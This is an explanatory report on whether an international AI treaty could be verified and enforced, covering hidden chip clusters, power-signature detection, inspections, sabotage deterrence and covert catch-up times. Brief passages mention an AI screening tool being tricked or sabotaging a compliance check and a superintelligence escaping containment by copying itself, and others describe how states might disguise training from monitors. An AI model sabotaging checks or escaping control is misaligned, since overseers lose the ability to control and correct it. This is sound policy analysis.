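Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling plant is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates for four sizes of site. The power figure for the largest was simply scaled up from the others.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power draw | Cooling plant | Can outsiders find it? |
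|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large | Yes, normally; hiding it would be difficult but not certainly impossible |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly, if nobody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Much less reliably |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Hardly, from outside |

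Cooling equipment can reveal a large AI site in satellite images, but smaller sites are harder to spot. A site with 10,000 H100 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual. A chiller at a site with 1,000 chips does not stand out in this way, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

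Electricity records have the same problem. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. One estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could conceivably visit every data centre in the smaller group. Even the larger group leaves out the millions of shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges that use as much power as 100 chips. Inspectors also need the utility's help to see its records, whereas satellites work without the target country's consent.

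Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on a single open analysis, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every one in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four misses are too few to establish the smallest size that can be detected, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, especially by combining images with informants and intercepted messages. But the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say outsiders cannot rule out that a determined government has hidden a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

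### How many chips are already unaccounted for?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, though a single violator would have to own every untraced chip to reach it.

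Epoch AI estimates how many Nvidia chips the largest cloud companies have bought, but it has not tracked individual chips. It bases these estimates on Nvidia's comments on its earnings, analysts' estimates and the cloud companies' own investment figures. When a laboratory rents chips, Epoch AI counts them under the cloud company, so even an accurate figure for the owner may not show who uses the chips.

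Locating the chips is harder than naming their owners. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only about 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips, though it was looking for large sites and using public sources. Its list of data centres now covers 99 sites, which range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000 and have a combined computing capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. Under a treaty, owners would have to declare their chips, and inspectors could look for discrepancies between the declarations and the manufacturers' sales records instead of starting from satellite pictures.

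Some chips would still escape monitoring. A MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would do so under MIRI's draft treaty, but says nobody knows. Plan A's supporters are somewhat more optimistic. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, say about 99 percent of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The other 1 percent would be about 200,000 of today's chips. The AI Futures Project's most favourable estimate is that monitoring might reduce the unwatched share to 0.1 percent, or about 20,000 of today's chips.

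Hidden chips also wear out, and a violator could not easily replace them if inspectors controlled new production. The stock should therefore shrink, but MIRI's researcher knows of no good estimate of how fast.

### What this means for a cap on training

How much a hidden cluster matters depends on how low the cap is. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second. The table extends that arithmetic to other clusters and caps.

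| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with a fixed cap. MIRI's draft sets it at 10^24 FLOP, and a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues sets it at 10^25. Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* set it at 10^27.

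A cluster at the edge of what satellites can reliably detect would need eight years to exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but only about three days to exceed MIRI's cap of 10^24. To stop anyone from passing 10^24 FLOP within a year, inspectors would have to find every cluster of about 80 H100s, which outsiders can hardly distinguish from a shop's air conditioning. This is why MIRI's draft relies heavily on registering small clusters.

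A cap that satellites can check would have to be much higher. In a year, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. If inspectors can find any site of that size, they have a good chance of catching anyone who tries to break a cap at that level within a year. But a cap of 10^26 would allow a run larger than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, and a cap of 10^27 would allow one twice the size of Grok 4's. A cap that satellites can check would therefore permit models as good as many of today's best. Enforcing a cap that forbids such models would depend on chip records, inspections and informants.

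Better algorithms weaken even the high cap, because someone planning an eight-year training run would finish sooner by waiting for them. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the slow end of the estimates in the previous section, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^26 in two years, and 10,000 H100s could then reach it in under 11 months. If it falls sixteenfold a year, waiting one year would reduce the training time to about six months.

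For this reason, Baker, Kulp and colleagues doubt in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that verification can hold any fixed limit forever. They would use it mainly to make sure that governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Governments that needed more time could also limit chip production and perhaps large experiments with algorithms, at considerable cost.

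A project could also break the cap without building a superintelligence. With 10,000 H100s, a hidden project could match Epoch's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute in about six months. If it also needed ten times that compute for research as a whole, as OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests, it would take over five years. With 500,000 H100s, it could do all of this in less than six weeks. MIRI's range therefore includes projects that would need years to catch up with last year's frontier and others that would need only weeks.

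A hidden cluster matters less if legal AI development continues. Rodriguez and Cox report the argument that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects allowed under Plan A, which slows development. In a discussion of the stricter Plan S, which halts it, one participant conceded that 100,000 hidden chips might give a strategic advantage under Plan S but would give little under Plan A. A halt needs better detection than a slowdown because it removes the lawful competitors that would otherwise stay ahead of a cheater.

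### Checking the data centres that everyone knows about

A violator that could do forbidden work in a declared building might not need a hidden one. Baker and colleagues describe six safeguards against this, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their work | Hard to secure; older chips may need replacing |
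| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with what the owner declared | Unsolved technical problems; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Needs trusted computers to rerun samples |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
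| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other | Other parties cannot easily check the evidence |

Each of the six layers contains tools for checking declared computing and for finding undeclared clusters. If each layer independently had an even chance of detecting a given violation, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. Real layers would be less independent, because a government that can intimidate whistleblowers can also coach the people inspectors interview.

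Adding layers does not help much if they all cover the same activity. Baker and colleagues note that a violator will choose whichever part of the rules is easiest to evade, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch 98 percent of forbidden runs in declared data centres but only 40 percent of hidden clusters. A rational cheater would build a hidden cluster and face a 40 percent chance of being caught.

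A power meter could detect AI training from the regular rhythm of its power use. During training, thousands of chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Computers that answer users' questions don't have this rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect it. Their method needs only two readings a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

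With a full day of readings, the method detected at least 87 percent of training runs that used the most successful of eight disguises. In small-scale tests, that disguise forced the operator to use about two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model. But Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre with many chips. Other machines with a similar cycle could also cause false alarms, and a meter at a declared site cannot detect activity at an undeclared site.

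Plan A would remove the fast network that links racks of chips, because training relies on it much more than serving users does. Each rack would keep a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second, so sending one full update of a trillion-parameter model would take about a day. But researchers are developing training methods that exchange less data, and nobody has shown how well these would work on the thousands of racks in a frontier data centre.

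*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the most encouraging broad assessment, even though its assumptions are pessimistic. It assumes that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work.

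Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would put specialised monitoring hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides had checked and trusted, where they could analyse the records without revealing them to each other. States could already verify agreements to pool resources, such as a joint research project. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years, because the weapons move around and governments will not want rivals to examine them.

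### Employees, inspectors and informants

Whistleblowers can reveal a project that satellites would not detect. Scher catalogues 28 ways to check restrictions on AI research and ranks whistleblowers first for covert projects. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could also promise asylum to the informant's family.

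If 200 people worked on a secret project and each had an independent 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one of them would report it within a year. Such estimates may be unreliable, since the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of people and went 17 years without a defector. Fear, patriotism and closed borders can reduce each person's chance of reporting almost to zero, and they affect everyone at once.

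Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question a facility's staff. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, although its presence could discourage frank answers. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening, so they would not settle whether a researcher is telling the truth.

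The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Treaty inspectors could similarly work inside the main AI companies, reading plans and attending meetings. They would make it harder for a company to continue forbidden work under another name, but they would see little of a secret laboratory elsewhere that had hired the company's staff.

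Scher proposes international search warrants for suspicious sites. An international judge, whom the host country had agreed to appoint, could approve a search of buildings and computers. Research usually leaves notes, code and records of experiments, so a search might find evidence even after the chips were gone. But the warrants would achieve little if governments were as reluctant to use them as they have been to demand challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty.

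### Research is harder to check than chips

MIRI's draft also restricts research, since better algorithms would gradually make a limit on chips ineffective. Research is harder to detect than a large data center because it can be done without conspicuous infrastructure such as a cooling plant. About half of the innovations that Barnett examined needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, and Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

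It is also unclear exactly what inspectors should look for. MIRI's researchers admit they do not yet have a good working definition of the research they want to restrict. A method that makes a chatbot cheaper to run may also make a dangerous model cheaper to train, so inspectors would need a rule for deciding which work is legal.

A secret project would be easier to find because few people can advance frontier AI. Scher puts their number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and a much smaller number may be critical. Inspectors could concentrate on these people and their employers. For declared organisations, Scher suggests having at least five employees from different divisions regularly attest that no forbidden research is under way. He also suggests using AI to screen code and report only possible violations, so that inspectors need not read trade secrets. But inspectors would have to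 know that the screening covered everything, that nobody could trick the AI, and that the AI would not sabotage the check.

New ideas become easier to detect when researchers test them at scale. Under MIRI's proposal, anyone who used more than 10^22 FLOP for training would have to give inspectors the code, and software could check whether it used only approved methods. A cluster of 16 H100s would reach that threshold in about 18 days at 40 percent utilisation. A researcher might still develop a promising idea on a handful of chips, but could not test it at scale on monitored hardware without revealing it.

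Finding a secret project becomes harder if AI systems take over the research. Anyone can copy a capable research model, and the copies, unlike human researchers, have no friends for inspectors to interview. Scher sees one advantage in that constant surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of human researchers. But the surveillance has to reach the chips those systems run on, and the chips may be hidden.

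### Would inspections expose too much?

Inspectors who can see enough to verify a training run may also learn how a company trains its models or how quickly a country could expand its military computing. Daley argues that better tools both ease and worsen this problem, because software that detects a forbidden run can also draw conclusions from the harmless data it receives. Fearing espionage, the inspected country restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. The other side then demands more access, which increases the fear of spying.

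The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1963. Underground nuclear tests could look like earthquakes to distant instruments, so the two countries discussed inspections on each other's territory. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Scientists could not prove either number right, because each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. The two sides did not agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

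Baker and colleagues think that technology can ease the conflict. In confidential computing, protected hardware runs an agreed test on a model and releases only the result. The two sides could also build a computing cluster, secured by both, that lets in a great deal of data but lets almost none out. If data could leave at only a thousand bits a second, leaking a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools.

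Such a narrow connection protects the weights much better than it protects ideas, because a new training method might fit on a few pages. Baker and colleagues also expect attackers to be able to break current versions of confidential computing. Daley says it remains conjecture whether any system can prove compliance without revealing secrets when the opponent is a state. He wants inspected countries to be able to check what inspectors collect and keep, which would reduce leaks but not end them.

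Governments might tolerate disclosing where their data centres are, even if they worry that an enemy could use the information to choose targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, despite a similar risk.

### Much of the technology is not ready

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A moves from early prototypes to near-total monitoring of the world's AI compute in about three years. He points out that the plan's own assessment lists essential systems that nobody has built and core work that is behind schedule or has not started. He also rejects calling this monitoring "trustless", because governments would still have to trust the initial chip declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes.

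The technical criticism is largely fair. Plan A's designers want to wipe each rack's memory periodically so that a forbidden training run could not build up there. In an early test, wiping one rack took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Baker and colleagues also say violators will probably be able to get around the chip features, network taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

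Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that Plan A's monitoring hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. The time needed to develop devices that can withstand a hostile government may be a bigger obstacle.

Some checks need no new devices. Baker and colleagues say governments could soon start whistleblower programmes and interviews, although nobody knows how well these would work. Inspectors can also confirm that a cluster has no power. Keeping a cluster off is crude and expensive for its owner, but a government that wants an immediate halt could use this option while engineers develop ways to let the chips run safely.

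Friedman would start with narrower measures, such as limited access to declared civilian clusters and joint tests for specific dangerous capabilities. These would not reveal a hidden project, but they would let rivals try out equipment and procedures before relying on them. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, who spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He argues that AI monitoring cannot take that long to develop, and suggests short rounds of testing that laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists could begin without a treaty. These would measure what each device detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

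## Could the countries that keep the rules stop a violator, or withstand its AI?

Governments that discover a forbidden AI project still have to stop it or be able to withstand the AI it produces. North Korea built a nuclear bomb even though other governments had discovered its weapons program.

### What MIRI's treaty would do to outsiders

Restraint by the United States and China would not be enough if they ignored everyone else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but enforced nothing elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

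The draft agreement would therefore reward countries for joining. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests giving them access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring, which might otherwise cost a small country more than it could justify.

The coalition would deny outsiders AI chips and the equipment to make them. Members would also refuse to import AI services from outside, so that foreign companies could not undercut domestic ones by skipping safety work. Citizens of member countries could not fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, so a rogue state would have to offer higher salaries to recruit them.

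If an outsider still made credible progress towards superintelligence, the draft treaty would let members take "protective actions". These would start with sanctions, then escalate to hacking the project to disrupt it, and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. In extreme cases members could destroy the project, while trying to limit harm to bystanders. A country that left the treaty would have 12 months to help neutralise its own large clusters, and the remaining members could still act against it if it later raced for superintelligence. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, a departing member must give three months' notice.

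Denying a country chips is slow, but it requires no attack, and it works best before the project starts. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a rogue state with little compute would need many years of research before better algorithms made up for the shortage. Later measures have to work much faster and depend on governments agreeing that a violation has occurred.

Under the draft treaty, a country accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's executive council calls for an inspection, the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, before the explanation was due. Passing that limit is a long way from building a superintelligence, so the delay might not matter. A bigger problem is that the council must agree to an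 inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so each could probably block an inspection of itself.

Governments would have more time to react if nobody had any AI chips. Scher and colleagues considered closing chip factories and destroying the existing stock. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would also lose today's useful AI, and because they think monitoring can work. One reader of Plan A favors going further, by destroying the most advanced chip-making machines and dispersing the teams that know how to build them.

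### Threatening to wreck a rival's project

Governments that cannot agree on a treaty could still restrain each other with threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call such an arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

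They reason that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence without trying to stop it. A rival that kept control of it could dominate everyone else, and if the rival lost control, everyone might die. Data centres are also relatively easy to sabotage because they are large, stay in one place and need constant power and cooling. Each government therefore has to expect others to sabotage any project aimed at dominance, which gives it less reason to start one. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a government would strike before the rival's project succeeded.

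*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as the situation great powers will face by default. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the possible steps, from cyberattacks and tampering with a model's training to destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also propose building data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people.

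### Would the threat work?

A threat works only if both sides know what would trigger it. Hendrycks has offered the example of a red line against thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help. He expects that such a project would take months to produce a superintelligence and that rivals could notice and disrupt it.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) disputes this because progress might be too fast for rivals to respond, and waiting until AIs are already doing the research leaves almost no room for error. There may also be no clear moment at which a project crosses the line, because AI takes over research gradually. A better programming model trained for ordinary customers is also better at AI research. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence agency would have to judge it from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence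 Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that governments would find it much harder to watch each other's progress than the theory assumes.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage gives governments the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to respond to a violation it cannot see, and it would need the inspections to see it. The government might instead threaten something unrelated to AI until the rival lets inspectors in, but that would be closer to blackmail than to deterrence, and the rival would have strong reason to resist.

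Sabotage may also only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to the last good copy if someone tampers with it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant around 2010, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's essay draws on, the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. MIRI acknowledges that these games are a limited sample.

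Delay still has some value. If a violator lost three months of every year to sabotage, a four-year project would take five years and four months, and other countries could use the extra time to prepare. But a government that expected to dominate the world would be unlikely to give up over a 16-month delay. To deter it, rivals might have to threaten its army or its economy as well, and that makes war more likely.

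In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics that capable nations would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make this less dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that governments could get better at monitoring and sabotaging rival projects. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is a good answer to anyone who hopes governments will stay passive, but it is weaker against the complaint about detection, since fearing a project does not help a government find it. MIRI also asks why governments have done so little beyond restricting exports if they have such strong reasons to stop each other's AI projects.

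MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the building of large clusters, which outsiders can see. Governments would lose some useful AI, but they would know when to act. MAIM would then become a way to enforce a limit like the one in MIRI's own treaty.

Even so, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that deterrence would be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would gradually make dangerous projects easier. The paper also argues that both threats of sabotage and an unrestrained race could escalate to nuclear war, but it does not settle which is worse.

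### When would an attack be legal?

Governments can generally impose economic sanctions and refuse to sell chips without breaking the law on the use of force. But Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits using force against another state or threatening to use it, so publicly threatening to bomb a data centre may be illegal even if no attack follows. The Charter makes exceptions for self-defence against an armed attack and for action authorised by the Security Council.

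Training an AI is not an armed attack, but many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires a need for self-defence that leaves "no moment for deliberation", and a government that bombed a half-finished training run would struggle to meet it. Some lawyers would let a state act at its last chance to prevent an attack, which fits a superintelligence that nobody could stop later. But the state would have to show that an attack was coming. If it feared that the builders would accidentally lose control of the AI, it would not be defending itself against an attack as lawyers usually understand the term.

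When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned it. Israel and the United States claimed self-defence when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and many international lawyers rejected the claim. The Council did not impose sanctions on the attackers in either case, so a government frightened enough might attack anyway and accept the condemnation.

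Hacking is harder to classify. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide by legal experts to the law of cyber operations, treats a hack as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. A hack that burned out thousands of chips would probably qualify. Secretly corrupting a training run might not, though it could still be illegal interference in another country.

A country that signed an AI treaty and broke it would have less legal protection than one that never joined. If one state breaks an obligation it owes to another, the injured state may respond with countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal, as long as they stop short of force. That could justify some kinds of hacking against the violator. A country that never joined has broken no such obligation, because a treaty creates no duties for states that have not accepted it.

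The UN Security Council could also bind countries outside a treaty. In 2004 it ordered all UN members, whatever treaties they had signed, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. It could in principle ban superintelligence projects everywhere and authorise force against them. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the Council could not act against any of them or a country they chose to protect.

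### A violator with nuclear weapons

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME in 2023 that countries that had agreed to stop frontier AI development should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, even at some risk of nuclear war. The case for such a strike depends on how much danger it removes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a violator's project has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, that a strike would halve that chance, and that a nuclear war would be half as bad as extinction. The strike is then worthwhile if it has less than a 10 percent chance of starting such a war. If the violator could rebuild, and the strike lowered the chance of extinction only to 9 percent, the acceptable chance of war would fall to 2 percent.

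Governments sometimes attack nuclear powers, as India did when it struck Pakistan in 2025, but usually in limited ways. Destroying a project that a nuclear power considered vital would be much riskier.

But a coalition that controlled the chip supply could hold back most nuclear powers without attacking them, because all except the United States and China depend on foreign chips for frontier AI. It could keep Russia or Pakistan far behind, as long as it started before they had built up a large stock.

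The hardest case is a violation by the United States or China. Each has nuclear weapons, a large stock of chips and the power to veto UN action, and a treaty would rely on them to restrain everyone else. If one of them cheated, the other could sabotage the project covertly or resume its own. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to either accept the risk that a secret project succeeds or take the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

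Plan A is meant to prepare for this by making progress reversible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that if the deal broke down, the two countries would destroy the computing capacity built since the deal began, for example through kill switches that each side controls in the other's data centres. The plan's name for this is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. A country would find it easier to press a switch that its rival had already accepted than to send missiles into a nuclear power's territory. However, a cheater could try to disable the switches, and its hidden chips would not have them.

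### How far behind would a covert project be?

If nobody can stop a covert project, its size matters more. In one branch of Plan A's scenario, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research and development, so the open projects have about 200 times as much computing capacity for research as the covert one.

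A reader asked why the covert project advances so slowly. The scenario's pause begins in early 2030, about a year before an unrestrained race would have produced superintelligence, yet the covert project seems to need until about 2044. One of the scenario's creators answered that compute drives most AI progress and the project has very little of it. Plan A also makes the legal projects advance mainly by adding chips, because a secret project could copy better algorithms but not the chips.

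Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* likewise reports an estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the plan's team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

A simple calculation gives much shorter times. Suppose all legal AI development stops, the covert project continues with the same chips, and better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given capability by g each year. The project then takes t years to reach the capability the open projects had on the day of the halt, where g^t = 200, so t = ln 200 / ln g. The table also shows the result for other numbers of hidden chips.

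| Yearly fall in the compute needed | 100,000 hidden | 500,000 hidden | 3 million hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 13 years | 10 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 6.3 years | 4.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 6 times | 3.9 years | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 16 times | 2.5 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |

Three million chips would be 1.5 percent of the 200 million. Astral Codex Ten says Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent, so this column assumes one violator owns all the untraced chips.

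The rates of 3, 6 and 16 come from an industry where thousands of researchers share ideas and test them on enormous clusters. A banned project would probably progress more slowly because it could not recruit openly, its chips would wear out, and it would have little compute for testing new ideas in large models. Under a full halt, it would also have no new legal models to copy. One reader discussing the AI Futures Project's scenario estimated, without giving a source, that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute.

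A ten-year catch-up for 500,000 chips implies that algorithms become only about 1.7 times more efficient each year. In the discussion of the stricter Plan S, one participant imagined a covert project progressing even more slowly, making its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient over ten years. At that rate, 1.3 to 1.6 times a year, a 200-fold gap would take 11 to 23 years to close. But these slow rates depend on people doing most of the research, which might not be the case if governments halted development only after AI could do it.

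Even a project that caught up to where AI development stood at the halt might not yet be able to build a superintelligence. If the halt came early, the project would still have years of work left.

### Staying ahead or standing still

Under a full halt, a violator that stays hidden long enough overtakes everyone else. Under a slowdown, the covert project can use the algorithms that legal projects publish, but the legal projects can use them too and can also buy new chips, so the covert project may never catch up.

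People disagree about how much this advantage matters. One participant in the discussion of Plan S doubted that the United States or China would even attempt a covert project in a world frightened enough to dismantle its chip industry. He thought spies had a better than 70 percent chance of finding such a project, and that the other country would then very likely bomb it. Neither country has deliberately bombed the other's territory since both acquired nuclear weapons.

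During a slowdown, countries accumulate chips and knowledge that they are not fully using. If the deal behind the slowdown then collapses, the race to superintelligence could be much faster and more dangerous than if the deal had never existed, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, companies would have to publish new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. The paper points out that a defector could use all the banned methods at once, and that more countries and companies would be able to do so each year. Another reader worried that sharing all research would mean dozens of companies could build a superintelligence, when otherwise only one might.

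How much this risk matters depends on how dangerous an ordinary race would be. Forethought notes that someone who thinks an ordinary race is 99 percent likely to kill everyone loses little by risking a faster one. But if the ordinary race has only a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and a shortage of chips would have kept it slow, a sudden breakdown of the agreement could make the danger much worse. Plan A's kill switches are meant to prevent this by destroying the new chips before anyone can use them in a race, but they cannot erase the published algorithms.

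### What a lead can protect against

If the legal projects do stay ahead, their better AI would help most against cyberattacks, because defenders can repair flaws that they find before attackers do. But users also have to install the repairs. If the defenders' AI is six months ahead and a hospital takes nine months to update its equipment, attackers have three months to get in. Scher and colleagues accept that defenders may eventually secure all critical systems, but they expect a dangerous period first. A slowdown would help by delaying the attackers' progress while hospitals and power companies catch up.

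A better AI helps defenders less in biology. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but mass vaccination in Western countries began only in December. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time. Health agencies now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. An unchecked outbreak that doubles every five days would grow about a millionfold in that time. Hendrycks and colleagues also think attackers have the advantage in biology. Governments can reduce that advantage, even without the better AI, by screening orders for synthetic DNA, storing good masks and improving ventilation.

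A lead helps against an uncontrolled superintelligence only if the defenders' AI is both powerful and obedient. Under MIRI's halt, the defenders would have little more than the models that existed when the halt began. Under Plan A, AIs as capable as the best human experts would be working in guarded data centres from the mid-2030s. They might help people find a covert project, or shut down an escaped AI while it still had only half a million chips. But Astral Codex Ten concedes that the security measures containing those AIs would not contain a superintelligence. Once an escaped AI had copied itself to other computers, destroying the original data centre would achieve little. To prevent this, governments have to stop the project before training ends.

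### Keeping a democratic lead instead of a treaty

If a lead in AI offers some protection, democracies might do better to preserve theirs than to seek a treaty with governments they distrust. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed this in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would advance its AI quickly, protect its supply chain and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries willing to support it. Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 also develop the strategy of keeping democracies ahead.

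In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that democracies could not stop or substantially slow AI because authoritarian countries would continue, but that denying those countries chips could gain democracies a few years, some of which they could spend building AI more carefully. This strategy has an advantage over a treaty because it does not require the likely violator to consent or be honest. It also fits the race model described earlier, in which a leader with a larger lead can be more cautious.

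The physicist Max Tegmark called the idea a delusion in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the democracies would win the race only to lose control of what they had built. Supporters can reply that the democracies would use their lead to solve that problem, but the lead has to be long enough. Rivals can shorten it by stealing a model. They might also sabotage the leader, as *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, predicts, because a democratic coalition that openly sought military superiority would look to Beijing like a bid for domination. The strategy also requires Washington to keep restricting chip sales, while Trump has argued that China will make its own chips if the United States refuses to sell.

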